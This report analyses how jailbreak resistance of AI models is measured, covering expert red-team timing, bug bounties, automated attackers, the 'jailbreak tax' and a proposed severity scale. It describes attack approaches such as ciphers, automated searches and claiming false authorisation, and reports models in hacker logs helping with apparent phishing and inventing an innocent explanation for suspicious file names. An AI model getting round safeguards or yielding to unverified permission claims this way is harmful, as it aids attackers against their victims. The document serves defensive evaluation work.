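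An ordinary system prompt can also have a large effect on how often jailbreaks succeed. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks against seven small open-weight models in their default state, then ran the same jailbreaks with system prompts that gave each model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. A personality prompt raised the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B from 2 to 58 per cent, and lowered that of a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B from 54 to 2 per cent.

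In 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities made the attack more successful. That is about what we would expect if the default were no safer or riskier than the personalities, because one of the five would then have the highest success rate five times in six, or in 17 or 18 pairings. The size of the changes is more worrying than their direction, since no personality was consistently safe or dangerous. Prompts that real users had shared, which give the model a job or role, also changed one attack's success rate by between −10 and +50 percentage points.

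The models in this study are old and small, and they had no classifiers around them. A separate classifier might block a harmful answer whatever personality the model had adopted, so resistance may vary less in large hosted systems. A test in the default state can't show whether it does, and a firm that builds a product on a hosted model nearly always adds its own system prompt. The firm can rerun a sample of known attacks with that prompt in place, which takes little effort compared with the original search for them.

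## Measuring resistance by the effort of expert attackers

Developers and governments have skilled people attack a system to look for new techniques, which automated tests with known attacks can't reveal. They record how long the attackers take to find a universal jailbreak.

### How testers time an attack

The expert testers receive a list of prohibited requests and look for one technique that gets most of them answered. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also requires a strong universal jailbreak to extract prohibited information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it. The time to jailbreak is the number of hours the testers need to find such a jailbreak.

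For a model that works as an agent, the list contains tasks instead of questions. Anthropic's tasks for Fable 5 included exploiting a vulnerability, developing ransomware and compromising a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if a tester failed, the safeguards were probably the reason.

An attacker's costs are easier to estimate from hours of work than from an attack success rate. If an expert charged a hypothetical $300 an hour, a jailbreak that took six hours would cost $1,800. That is far below the $14,200 minimum that FAR.AI calculated for a random search, although few people have the expert's skill.

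The measure is imprecise because a single search may be lucky or unlucky. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour and one search takes seven hours, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average time runs from about 2 to about 280 hours. Xander Davies of AISI, the speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls the measure a "pretty rough metric".

### Testers' advantages and handicaps

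Testers often know much more than a real attacker would. When AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. AISI could also read the monitoring models' reasoning, and OpenAI switched off some safeguards and enforcement so that AISI could test the parts separately. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI provided the exact wording of its policies and showed AISI in real time how the classifiers labelled its attempts.

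These conditions make jailbreaks quicker to find. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning may see at once which part of a request caused the block and change only that part, whereas an outsider has to guess. A tester whose account stays open also avoids the delays of bans. If the developer has switched off a layer of defense, the tester's jailbreak may not work on the finished product.

Real attackers do get some feedback. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that Fable 5's notices about switching to the older model let anyone work out what triggers the classifiers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden safeguards against one other use, developing rival AI models, because attackers can probe visible ones. Users objected, and within two days Anthropic announced that it would make these safeguards visible too, but warned that keeping them robust would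 then mean more false positives.

Testers can also be at a disadvantage compared with real attackers. In Anthropic's bounty programme for Fable 5's safeguards, participants didn't have the API access that paying customers have, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, as API customers can.

If testers fail despite inside information, that is stronger evidence of resistance than an outsider's failure. If they succeed, an outsider might still need much longer to do the same. A developer could measure how much this information helps by giving two equally skilled teams the same system and letting only one see the classifiers' labels.

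### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but some took far longer to find than others. In tests of biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, an expert needed only 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack that worked on one system. Jailbreaking another system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours of expert work and required a new attack. Both systems came out in 2024 or 2025.

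The second system took about 40 times as long to break. If both systems had been equally hard to break, with a constant chance of success per hour, the second would have taken at least 40 times as long only about 2 per cent of the time. AISI chose this pair to illustrate progress, so the calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. AISI attributes the improvement to additional safeguards and companies' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

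Progress in other areas was much slower. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours.

A model's general ability only weakly predicted its resistance to attacks. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the success rates of attacks from a public competition. More capable models were slightly more resistant on average, but differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its safeguards.

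Times from different years are hard to compare because the attackers improve. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, the attackers on his team develop more sophisticated methods. A system that lasted seven hours in 2026 may therefore be much stronger than one that lasted seven hours in 2025. AISI could check this by attacking an old system again with its current methods, if the developer still runs it.

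### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In April 2026 AISI's experts found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in about six hours, according to the South Korean news site Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes it as a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final fix because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration fault.

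AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds. In each, AISI reported the jailbreaks it found and OpenAI improved the system. AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round before the launch. Some worked for long agent tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its abilities on public hacking benchmarks.

OpenAI says it wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak. AISI often needed only hours, so GPT-5.6 hardly met that aim against a team with AISI's skill and inside information. AISI's repeated success is more worrying than how quickly it found any one jailbreak, because if only a few flaws had been responsible, OpenAI's fixes between rounds should eventually have stopped the testers.

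Four private firms also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on June 3, 2026. They could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch, but doesn't state how many universal jailbreaks they found or how long each one took.

### The record of Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* put the total time spent testing Fable 5's safeguards at thousands of hours. No tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. The total combines very different kinds of work, and testers did much of it on a stand-in, Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

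| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty programme | Stand-in | About 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bounty programme | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of agent tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Stand-in | About five days on each of two approaches | An exploit for a Firefox flaw and a few simpler tasks |

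Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. It found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an attack as well as to suspicious words.

The phrase "no universal jailbreak" understates AISI's progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a technique that got Fable 5 to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, an extended version sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but the testers couldn't reliably get it to complete long tasks. The early technique might have counted as a universal jailbreak in a test that used only questions. A stricter definition is reasonable when the main danger is a model that can carry out an intrusion, but it also makes it easier for a developer to report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak.

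AISI warns that its times for Fable 5 don't measure relative robustness and aren't directly comparable with its tests of other systems, so these results don't show that Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6. AISI had little time and had to adapt its methods substantially to long agent tasks. Some of what it learned may have helped it break GPT-5.6, which came out a month later.

Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. This prediction is more informative than its description of jailbreaking Fable 5 as "extremely difficult", because testers can prove the prediction wrong. The results so far are consistent with it, at least for universal jailbreaks of long agent tasks. But thousands of hours of testing did not prevent the narrow jailbreak in the Amazon report, which led the government to act three days after the launch.

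### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed the other

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI often found one for GPT-5.6 within hours. OpenAI may already have trained its safeguards against many of FAR.AI's attack components, which were mostly public, whereas AISI's experts could invent new techniques and revise them after each failure. AISI also had inside information, while FAR.AI used the ordinary API. Because the tests differed in all these ways, the results can't show how much of AISI's success came from skill and how much from access.

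OpenAI also compared Sol with Astra on known jailbreaks. Without classifiers, Sol refused 59 per cent of the cybersecurity prompts but only 5.8 per cent of those about high-risk biology. This suggests that Sol relied heavily on its classifiers against well-designed attacks.

That could explain both results. FAR.AI had to get its random combinations past the classifiers without any information about how they worked. AISI could watch the classifiers' decisions and adjust its attacks. Once an attack got past the classifiers, the model itself may have offered little further resistance.

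FAR.AI's test measures how well a system resists people who combine known techniques, while AISI's uses specialists who have inside help. Many criminals probably fall between these groups, since they can adapt an attack but can't read the monitor's reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the two tests leave a wide range for how long these criminals would need to jailbreak it. A test with experts who had only a normal paid account and faced the usual bans would give a better estimate.

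### Bounties

A bounty programme pays outsiders for jailbreaks and attracts more people, with more varied ideas, than a developer could easily hire. The public programme for Fable 5's safeguards received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes represent around 1,000 hours of work. That averages 36 seconds per attempt, so either most attempts were quick variations on earlier ones or the estimate of hours is too low. Two attempts succeeded, both on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses. Both depended on rewording or extra tools tailored to the task, so neither technique could easily have worked on other tasks.

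Bounties work less well when the target is very difficult, because people who never win stop trying. After its private programme had produced no successful jailbreaks, Anthropic switched to paying participants by the hour, partly to keep them interested. An unclaimed reward is also weak evidence that no jailbreak exists, because someone who finds one may keep it secret if it is worth more to them than the reward.

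### Automated attackers

Developers also use AI systems to run adaptive searches for jailbreaks. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip for such searches on GPT-5.6, which would take a single A100 about 80 years. Some of the searches used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns from its successes. The best universal jailbreak from these searches is the one OpenAI tested on CyberGym.

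AISI's experts still found other universal jailbreaks within hours. GPU-hours are therefore a poor measure of how thorough a search was, since a program can use almost any amount of computing time on variations of one idea. The figures for different models aren't comparable either. OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for GPT-6 Astra, but this covers only one part of the search and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer attackers achieve more with the same amount of computing.

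Anthropic's automated test is easier to interpret because it used the same kind of attacker on several models. The attacker was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained to help with any request. It could send up to 400 messages, break a task into small pieces, and go back to an earlier point when it was blocked. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent for Fable 5.

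Such a large drop is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger than the older models', at least against this attacker. It probably exaggerates the improvement against unfamiliar attackers, because Anthropic had used attacks from its own automated systems to train the classifiers. Anthropic doesn't regard the remaining 5 per cent as a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

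An automated attacker can test every new version of a system, which would be slow and expensive with human experts. It can also give the experts a starting point for finding kinds of attack that it missed.

### What it means when testers find nothing

Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra that would unblock behaviour OpenAI's policies prohibit while leaving the model able to do the work, but found none. However, OpenAI found the new techniques mentioned earlier in its own searches. Much of this internal work used Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The firms had less information, though they could see when different stages of the system blocked a request. If OpenAI had relied only on the firms, it might have released Astra without discovering those techniques.

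OpenAI doesn't list AISI among the outside organisations that tested Astra for jailbreaks, so its published results can't be compared directly with AISI's rounds on GPT-5.6. Those rounds are still relevant to the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, because OpenAI gave both models the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. The models themselves are harder to jailbreak than before. Without classifiers, GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8 per cent of the known cybersecurity jailbreaks, about 20 percentage points more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

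A search that finds no jailbreaks still gives a minimum for the average time needed to find one. If testers have a constant chance of success per hour and find nothing in h hours, then with 95 per cent confidence the average time to jailbreak is at least about h/3. For the 1,000 hours of the public bounty programme, this minimum is about 330 hours.

That calculation treats every hour of work as equally productive. A thousand people trying for an hour each may all give up at the same early obstacle, while one expert working for several weeks can learn how the classifiers react and build on partial successes. AISI's testers worked this way on Fable 5, extending a technique for single questions into one that sometimes worked on longer tasks. The 330-hour minimum therefore applies to people like those in the bounty programme, with the same tools and restrictions, and AISI's team might need much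 less time.

It also applies only to the system they attacked. The public bounty programme used Opus 4.8, whose probe Anthropic had trained separately from Fable 5's, so a jailbreak that failed on one model might have worked on the other. Even small changes to a system can affect whether an attack works. Trajectory Labs developed its Firefox attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch version.

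Anthropic has changed the system several times since those tests, beginning with the classifier it added after the Amazon report. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's, but it now lets the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. Allowing these searches removes some false positives but gives attackers more permitted requests in which to hide a prohibited one.

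Testers may not always have the access to repeat the work on each new model. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release. Testers could use Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards, to measure how much ability Fable 5.1 retains when jailbroken.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since replaced the versions these experts attacked. Rerunning the experts' best attacks on a new version would show whether old weaknesses have returned. To measure how long the new version can resist a fresh search for weaknesses, a developer has to let skilled people attack the exact configuration that customers will use.

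## Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Two jailbreaks that take experts equally long to find can differ greatly in how much they help an attacker. One might let the attacker use the model's full ability to carry out an intrusion, while the other produces muddled answers or help that a free tool would also give. To measure this difference, a developer has to compare the jailbroken model with the same model in normal use and with whatever else the attacker could use.

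### The jailbreak tax

Researchers call the ability that a model loses while jailbroken the *jailbreak tax*:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

For example, one of the attacks described earlier lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2 to 49 per cent, a relative drop, or "jailbreak tax", of 34 per cent.

Kristina Nikolić and colleagues introduced the term "jailbreak tax" in 2025 for the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken. Checking whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work is difficult and dangerous, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke the models. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92 per cent. Developers could therefore hope that attackers who needed complicated jailbreaks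 would end up with a much less useful model.

That hope has weakened as models have improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 hid the request in a cipher. The researchers measured the models' accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions on biological knowledge and reasoning. They tried each jailbreak with ten styles of prompt and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent when allowed to think for as long as possible.

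Much of the difference comes from ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode some that Haiku 4.5 could not, and a model that can't decode a question can only guess at the answer. Jailbreaks also lowered performance more when they added more text to the prompt or the questions required more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the tax was 21.8 per cent on the test that depended most on reasoning and 12.0 per cent on the one that depended least.

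The strongest attack was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search from the UK AI Security Institute that triggers many flags as it runs. It reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2 per cent, and got 92 to 100 per cent of a small set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model. Some complex ciphers also got past the classifiers more than half the time, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. Zhu and colleagues found that versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier didn't reduce the model's accuracy any more than other versions did. They recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to make a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release.

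Multiple-choice tests probably understate the jailbreak tax, because random guessing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If a model's score falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the formula gives a tax of 25 per cent. If we subtract the 25 points expected from guessing from each score, the loss is 20 points out of 55, or 36 per cent.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on long tasks than on single questions. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by 40 per cent on average. Small losses can accumulate over many steps. If a task has 25 steps that must all succeed, and a jailbreak makes each step 2 per cent less likely to succeed, the whole task becomes about 40 per cent less likely to succeed (1 − 0.98²⁵). The reduction would be smaller for an agent that corrects its mistakes.

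The loss of performance on long tasks also depends on the jailbreak. The universal jailbreak that OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 reduced performance on software vulnerability tasks by less than 1 per cent. A developer therefore can't assume that a jailbroken agent will perform badly, though many people who copy a cipher from a forum will probably get one that does.

### What the attacker could already do

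A model that loses much of its capability when jailbroken can still be the best one available to an attacker. Opus 4.6, jailbroken and thinking for as long as possible, scored higher on all five tests than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in normal use. The harm depends on how much more capable the jailbroken model is than the tools the attacker already has.

Suppose a new model can do 80 of 100 hacking tasks in normal use, and a model that anyone can download can do 55. With a jailbreak that has a tax of 25 per cent, the new model can do 60, a gain of five tasks over the downloadable model. With a jailbreak that has no tax, the gain is 25. If someone then releases a downloadable model that can do 60, the gain from the taxed jailbreak falls to about zero, although neither the jailbreak nor the new model has changed. Counting tasks oversimplifies the comparison, since the jailbroken model might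 do some tasks that the downloadable one can't, and those could be the most harmful.

Anthropic made this kind of comparison after Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws. It found that several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to its strongest model.

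Such a comparison is convincing only if the weaker models get no hints, because finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than confirming one in a file a tester has already picked out. The result also covers only the flaws in the report, and the same technique might have found others that the weaker models would miss.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Those events led Anthropic to propose a common scale for grading jailbreaks. It drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access to its strongest models, and published the draft in July 2026. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and a jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

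| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
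| Discoverability | The technique takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who is already good at hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that produces many exploits but few that work gets a lower score for capability gain, because picking out the working ones takes an expert's judgement. The jailbreak tax therefore affects the grade through both the quality of the output and the number of retries an attacker needs.

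The scorer starts with capability gain. If it is zero, the scoring ends and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, and can then use judgement to raise this level but never to lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known jailbreaks.

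*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is CJS-0. For discoverability, the scale distinguishes between techniques that are already public, those a red team could find with ordinary effort, and those that take specialist work.

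Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Adding the scores fits this intention if each point multiplies the danger. If each point tripled it, for example, two extra points would make a jailbreak nine times as dangerous, whichever axes they came from. A zero for capability gain cancels the other scores, since a technique that gives attackers nothing new is no more dangerous when thousands of people know it. The other scores still count when discoverability is zero, which is sensible because a secret technique can leak.

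With a single total, a public trick that helps attackers slightly might score the same as a secret technique that helps them enormously. The developer should patch the trick at once, but for the secret technique it may be more important to control who hears about it and to search old conversations for signs of its use. Publishing the four scores next to the level would make the difference clear.

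Anthropic plans to use the grades to decide how fast to respond. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the baseline affects a grade. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. Attackers could use the flaw to steal data or install ransomware. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, an estimated 10 per cent of all digital assets, including web applications and servers, were vulnerable when security researchers discovered it in November 2021. A patch followed in December.

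Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe if no other tool or model could find the flaw, because it would have given an attacker a way into a large part of the internet before defenders knew about the flaw. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find it has a capability gain of zero and is rated CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

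Log4Shell is still dangerous to anyone who hasn't installed the patch. The zero means only that an attacker looking for unpatched servers doesn't need the jailbreak.

### Comparison with scores for software flaws

Anthropic uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, as its model for a shared standard. Log4Shell, for example, scores 10. The official specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, lowers a flaw's score if nobody has exploited it and no exploit code or instructions are public, so scores can change over time.

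Public attack tools therefore have opposite effects on the two scales. When someone publishes an exploit for a flaw, CVSS no longer reduces the flaw's score, because the owner of the flawed system is in more danger. The same publication can lower the CJS score of a jailbreak that produces such exploits, because attackers need the jailbreak less. Both changes make sense, but a government official used to CVSS could easily misread a low CJS level as meaning that the output is harmless.

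The history of CVSS also suggests how people might misuse a jailbreak scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) recounts that US federal agencies and many companies used CVSS scores for years to set repair deadlines, even though the basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. It cites research that found this method no better than choosing flaws to fix at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced it with a decision procedure meant to account for these factors.

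None of the four CJS axes measures whether attackers are already using a jailbreak. This should be easier to find out than it was for software, because a company that sells a program usually can't see attacks on its customers' computers, while the developer of a hosted model can search its own stored conversations for a reported technique. Evidence of real use could be a fifth axis, or at least a standard reason to raise the level.

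Resilient Cyber also wants the grade to reflect what the jailbroken model can access, since a customer service chatbot and an agent that controls a company's servers pose very different risks. That access matters a great deal for prompt injection, where the attacker takes over someone else's agent, but less for the jailbreaks that CJS covers, because a criminal who misuses a hosted model can usually connect it to their own tools.

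*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a rival scale that does include one feature of agents. The paper came out four days before Anthropic first described its four axes. The scale would grade jailbreaks by universality, depth (whether a jailbreak works for one question, a conversation or a long agent task), unlocks (how dangerous the output is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique). The UK AI Security Institute's technique for Fable 5 gained depth within days, which Anthropic's scale would reflect only indirectly, through breadth and capability gain. A separate score for depth seems worth having for models that can carry out intrusions.

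### Who sets the baseline

The capability gain score depends on which tools the scorer counts as available. Anthropic counts weaker AI models, and when it checked the Amazon report, five of the eight models it named for the exploit test were its own. Including its own models didn't affect the score in that case, because Kimi K2.7 passed both tests and no one can withdraw a downloaded model. But a developer or its competitors can lower the scores of future jailbreaks by releasing capable models with light safeguards.

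Suppose two companies offer equally capable hosted models, and attackers can jailbreak both. Each jailbreak has a capability gain of zero relative to the other model. Each company can truthfully say that fixing only its own model would achieve little, since attackers would switch to the other. But if both companies fixed their models, attackers would lose that capability altogether. FAR.AI found cheap cyber jailbreaks for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that this scenario is plausible.

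One solution would be to calculate capability gain twice. The first score would compare the jailbreak with everything available, including rivals' jailbroken models, to show how urgent a repair is today. The second would compare it only with tools that nobody can withdraw, such as public scanners and open-weight models, to show what the industry could prevent if every developer secured its models. Governments would have good reason to look at the second score, since they can put pressure on all the companies at once.

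Open-weight models trail the best hosted models by some months, so even the baseline of tools that can't be revoked keeps rising. A severity grade therefore needs a date, and the developer has to recalculate it periodically. A falling grade can be bad news, because it may mean that attackers have found an easier way to do the same harm.

### Who should do the grading

Developers have an interest in low grades. The rule that judgement can only raise a level limits one way of getting a low grade, but scorers also use judgement when they decide how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, and a zero there ends the process. Anthropic also wrote the scale just after a dispute over a jailbreak that, by the company's own tests, would score zero or close to it on the most important axis. That timing is a good reason for someone other than the developer to do the scoring, even if capability gain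 is the right thing to measure.

CNAS would have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test variations of it on models from across the industry, and then assess its severity. This would establish the baseline by experiment instead of relying on the developer's account. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards group such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for flaws in AI. The article's author helped found that project and admits to being biased. The project's founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA, so it could be a practical place to agree on a common scale.

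Anthropic has begun to use the scale in its own safety claims. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, which links to the July draft, Anthropic reports that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This does not rule out jailbreaks at the next level down, CJS-3 (high). The claim is also easier to meet before release than it sounds, because a jailbreak that hired testers find and keep confidential can score zero for discoverability, which lowers its total however much it would help an attacker. Before releasing a model, the developer could report the worst capability gain and breadth that testers achieved, and leave out discoverability until outsiders have had a chance to look for jailbreaks.

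Independent graders might still disagree, particularly about capability gain, because judging it requires knowledge of both hacking and the latest models. A developer and two outside teams could grade the same 20 jailbreaks separately and compare the results. If their grades often differed by more than one level, the scale would be too imprecise for deciding when a government should step in, though it could still help a developer choose which jailbreak to fix first.

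## Why strong hacking ability makes misuse harder to block

A jailbreak is more valuable to an attacker when the model can do things that no other tool can. Strong hacking ability also makes it harder to tell attackers from legitimate users and to stop the attackers in time.

A programmer might ask an assistant to look for security flaws in a login page. If the model is weak, its developer can allow the request, because the answer will contain little that a free scanner would miss. A strong model might find a serious flaw that nobody else knows about. A wrong decision about the request therefore matters much more with the strong model, even though the request is no more suspicious.

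### Permission is invisible

Finding a flaw is the first step towards either fixing or exploiting it. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks, do much of what criminals do. They find a way in, gain further privileges and move from one machine to the next. Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The model can't see the contract between a tester and a client, and a user can easily invent one.

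*Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat intelligence group Talos, shows how attackers take advantage of this. Talos studied logs of prompts that hackers had sent to AI models. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online and mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Usually the user just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some users said they owned the target, and others said they were hunting for bug bounties or playing capture the flag, a contest in which people hack systems set up for the purpose.

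One operator repeatedly described his work as capture the flag, though his targets seemed to be live services, including surveillance camera platforms. Another wanted to send account notices to people who had probably never had an account. The model first called this "phishing-adjacent", but reversed its view when the operator claimed that the addresses belonged to former users. It also made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested they did not.

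Some models did refuse, including one that would not run an exploit against a company's website without written authorisation. In other sessions with the same operator, a short claim to own the site was enough to get help with password attacks.

We can't estimate from these logs how often safeguards work. The logs come from people careless enough to expose them, and an attacker who gave up after the first refusal would leave little for Talos to find. But simply claiming to have permission often worked, and that claim is poor evidence because a dishonest user can make it as easily as an honest one.

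A more detailed claim of permission isn't necessarily more credible. One bounty hunter gave the model a file listing which systems a real programme allowed people to test, which it excluded, and what it paid for each kind of flaw. Talos thinks this person was legitimate, but a criminal could write a similar file. In other cases, Talos found it difficult to tell whether someone was working for a client or had invented one to persuade the model. A classifier that has to decide within seconds is unlikely to do better than analysts who can read the whole log.

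### Four categories and a safety margin

Since Anthropic can't verify most users' intentions, it sorts cybersecurity requests mainly by how much they could help attackers compared with defenders. The table shows the categories it published for Fable 5 in July 2026.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, copying stolen data out of a network | Block |
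| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, responding to an intrusion | Allow |

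Even the prohibited category includes some legitimate work. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use techniques for evading security software, but it blocks these techniques because they are so useful in real attacks.

The two dual-use categories are particularly hard to separate in vulnerability finding. Someone who asks a model to check a program usually doesn't know what flaws it contains, so the request looks the same whether the model finds a common mistake or a flaw that only a top expert would notice. The classifier may therefore need the model's answer to determine which category applies.

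Anthropic handles this uncertainty by blocking some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. For Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material that was probably harmless. Anthropic classifies the technique in the Amazon report as this kind of jailbreak.

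### What it costs to catch nearly everything

A simple model shows why the margin is expensive. Suppose a classifier gives every request a score for how harmful it looks. The scores of legitimate requests form one bell curve and those of harmful requests form another, equally wide, with a mean d standard deviations higher. To catch 99 per cent of harmful requests, the developer has to put the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the harmful mean. The classifier then wrongly blocks this share of legitimate requests:

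false positive rate = 1 − Φ(d − 2.33)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Catching 99.9 per cent means replacing 2.33 with 3.09.

| Distance between the means (d) | Legitimate requests blocked to catch 99% of harmful ones | To catch 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 18% |
| 3 | 25% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 86% |

When a classifier's mean scores for harmful and legitimate requests are only 2 standard deviations apart, a threshold that catches 99 per cent of harmful requests also blocks most legitimate ones. If the developer settles for catching 80 per cent, the classifier blocks about 12 per cent of legitimate requests.

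Real scores may not follow bell curves, but a developer faces the same kind of choice whenever the two groups' scores overlap. A better classifier can reduce the overlap only up to a point, because any classifier has to give the same score to identical requests with identical histories, even if one comes from an authorised tester and the other from a criminal.

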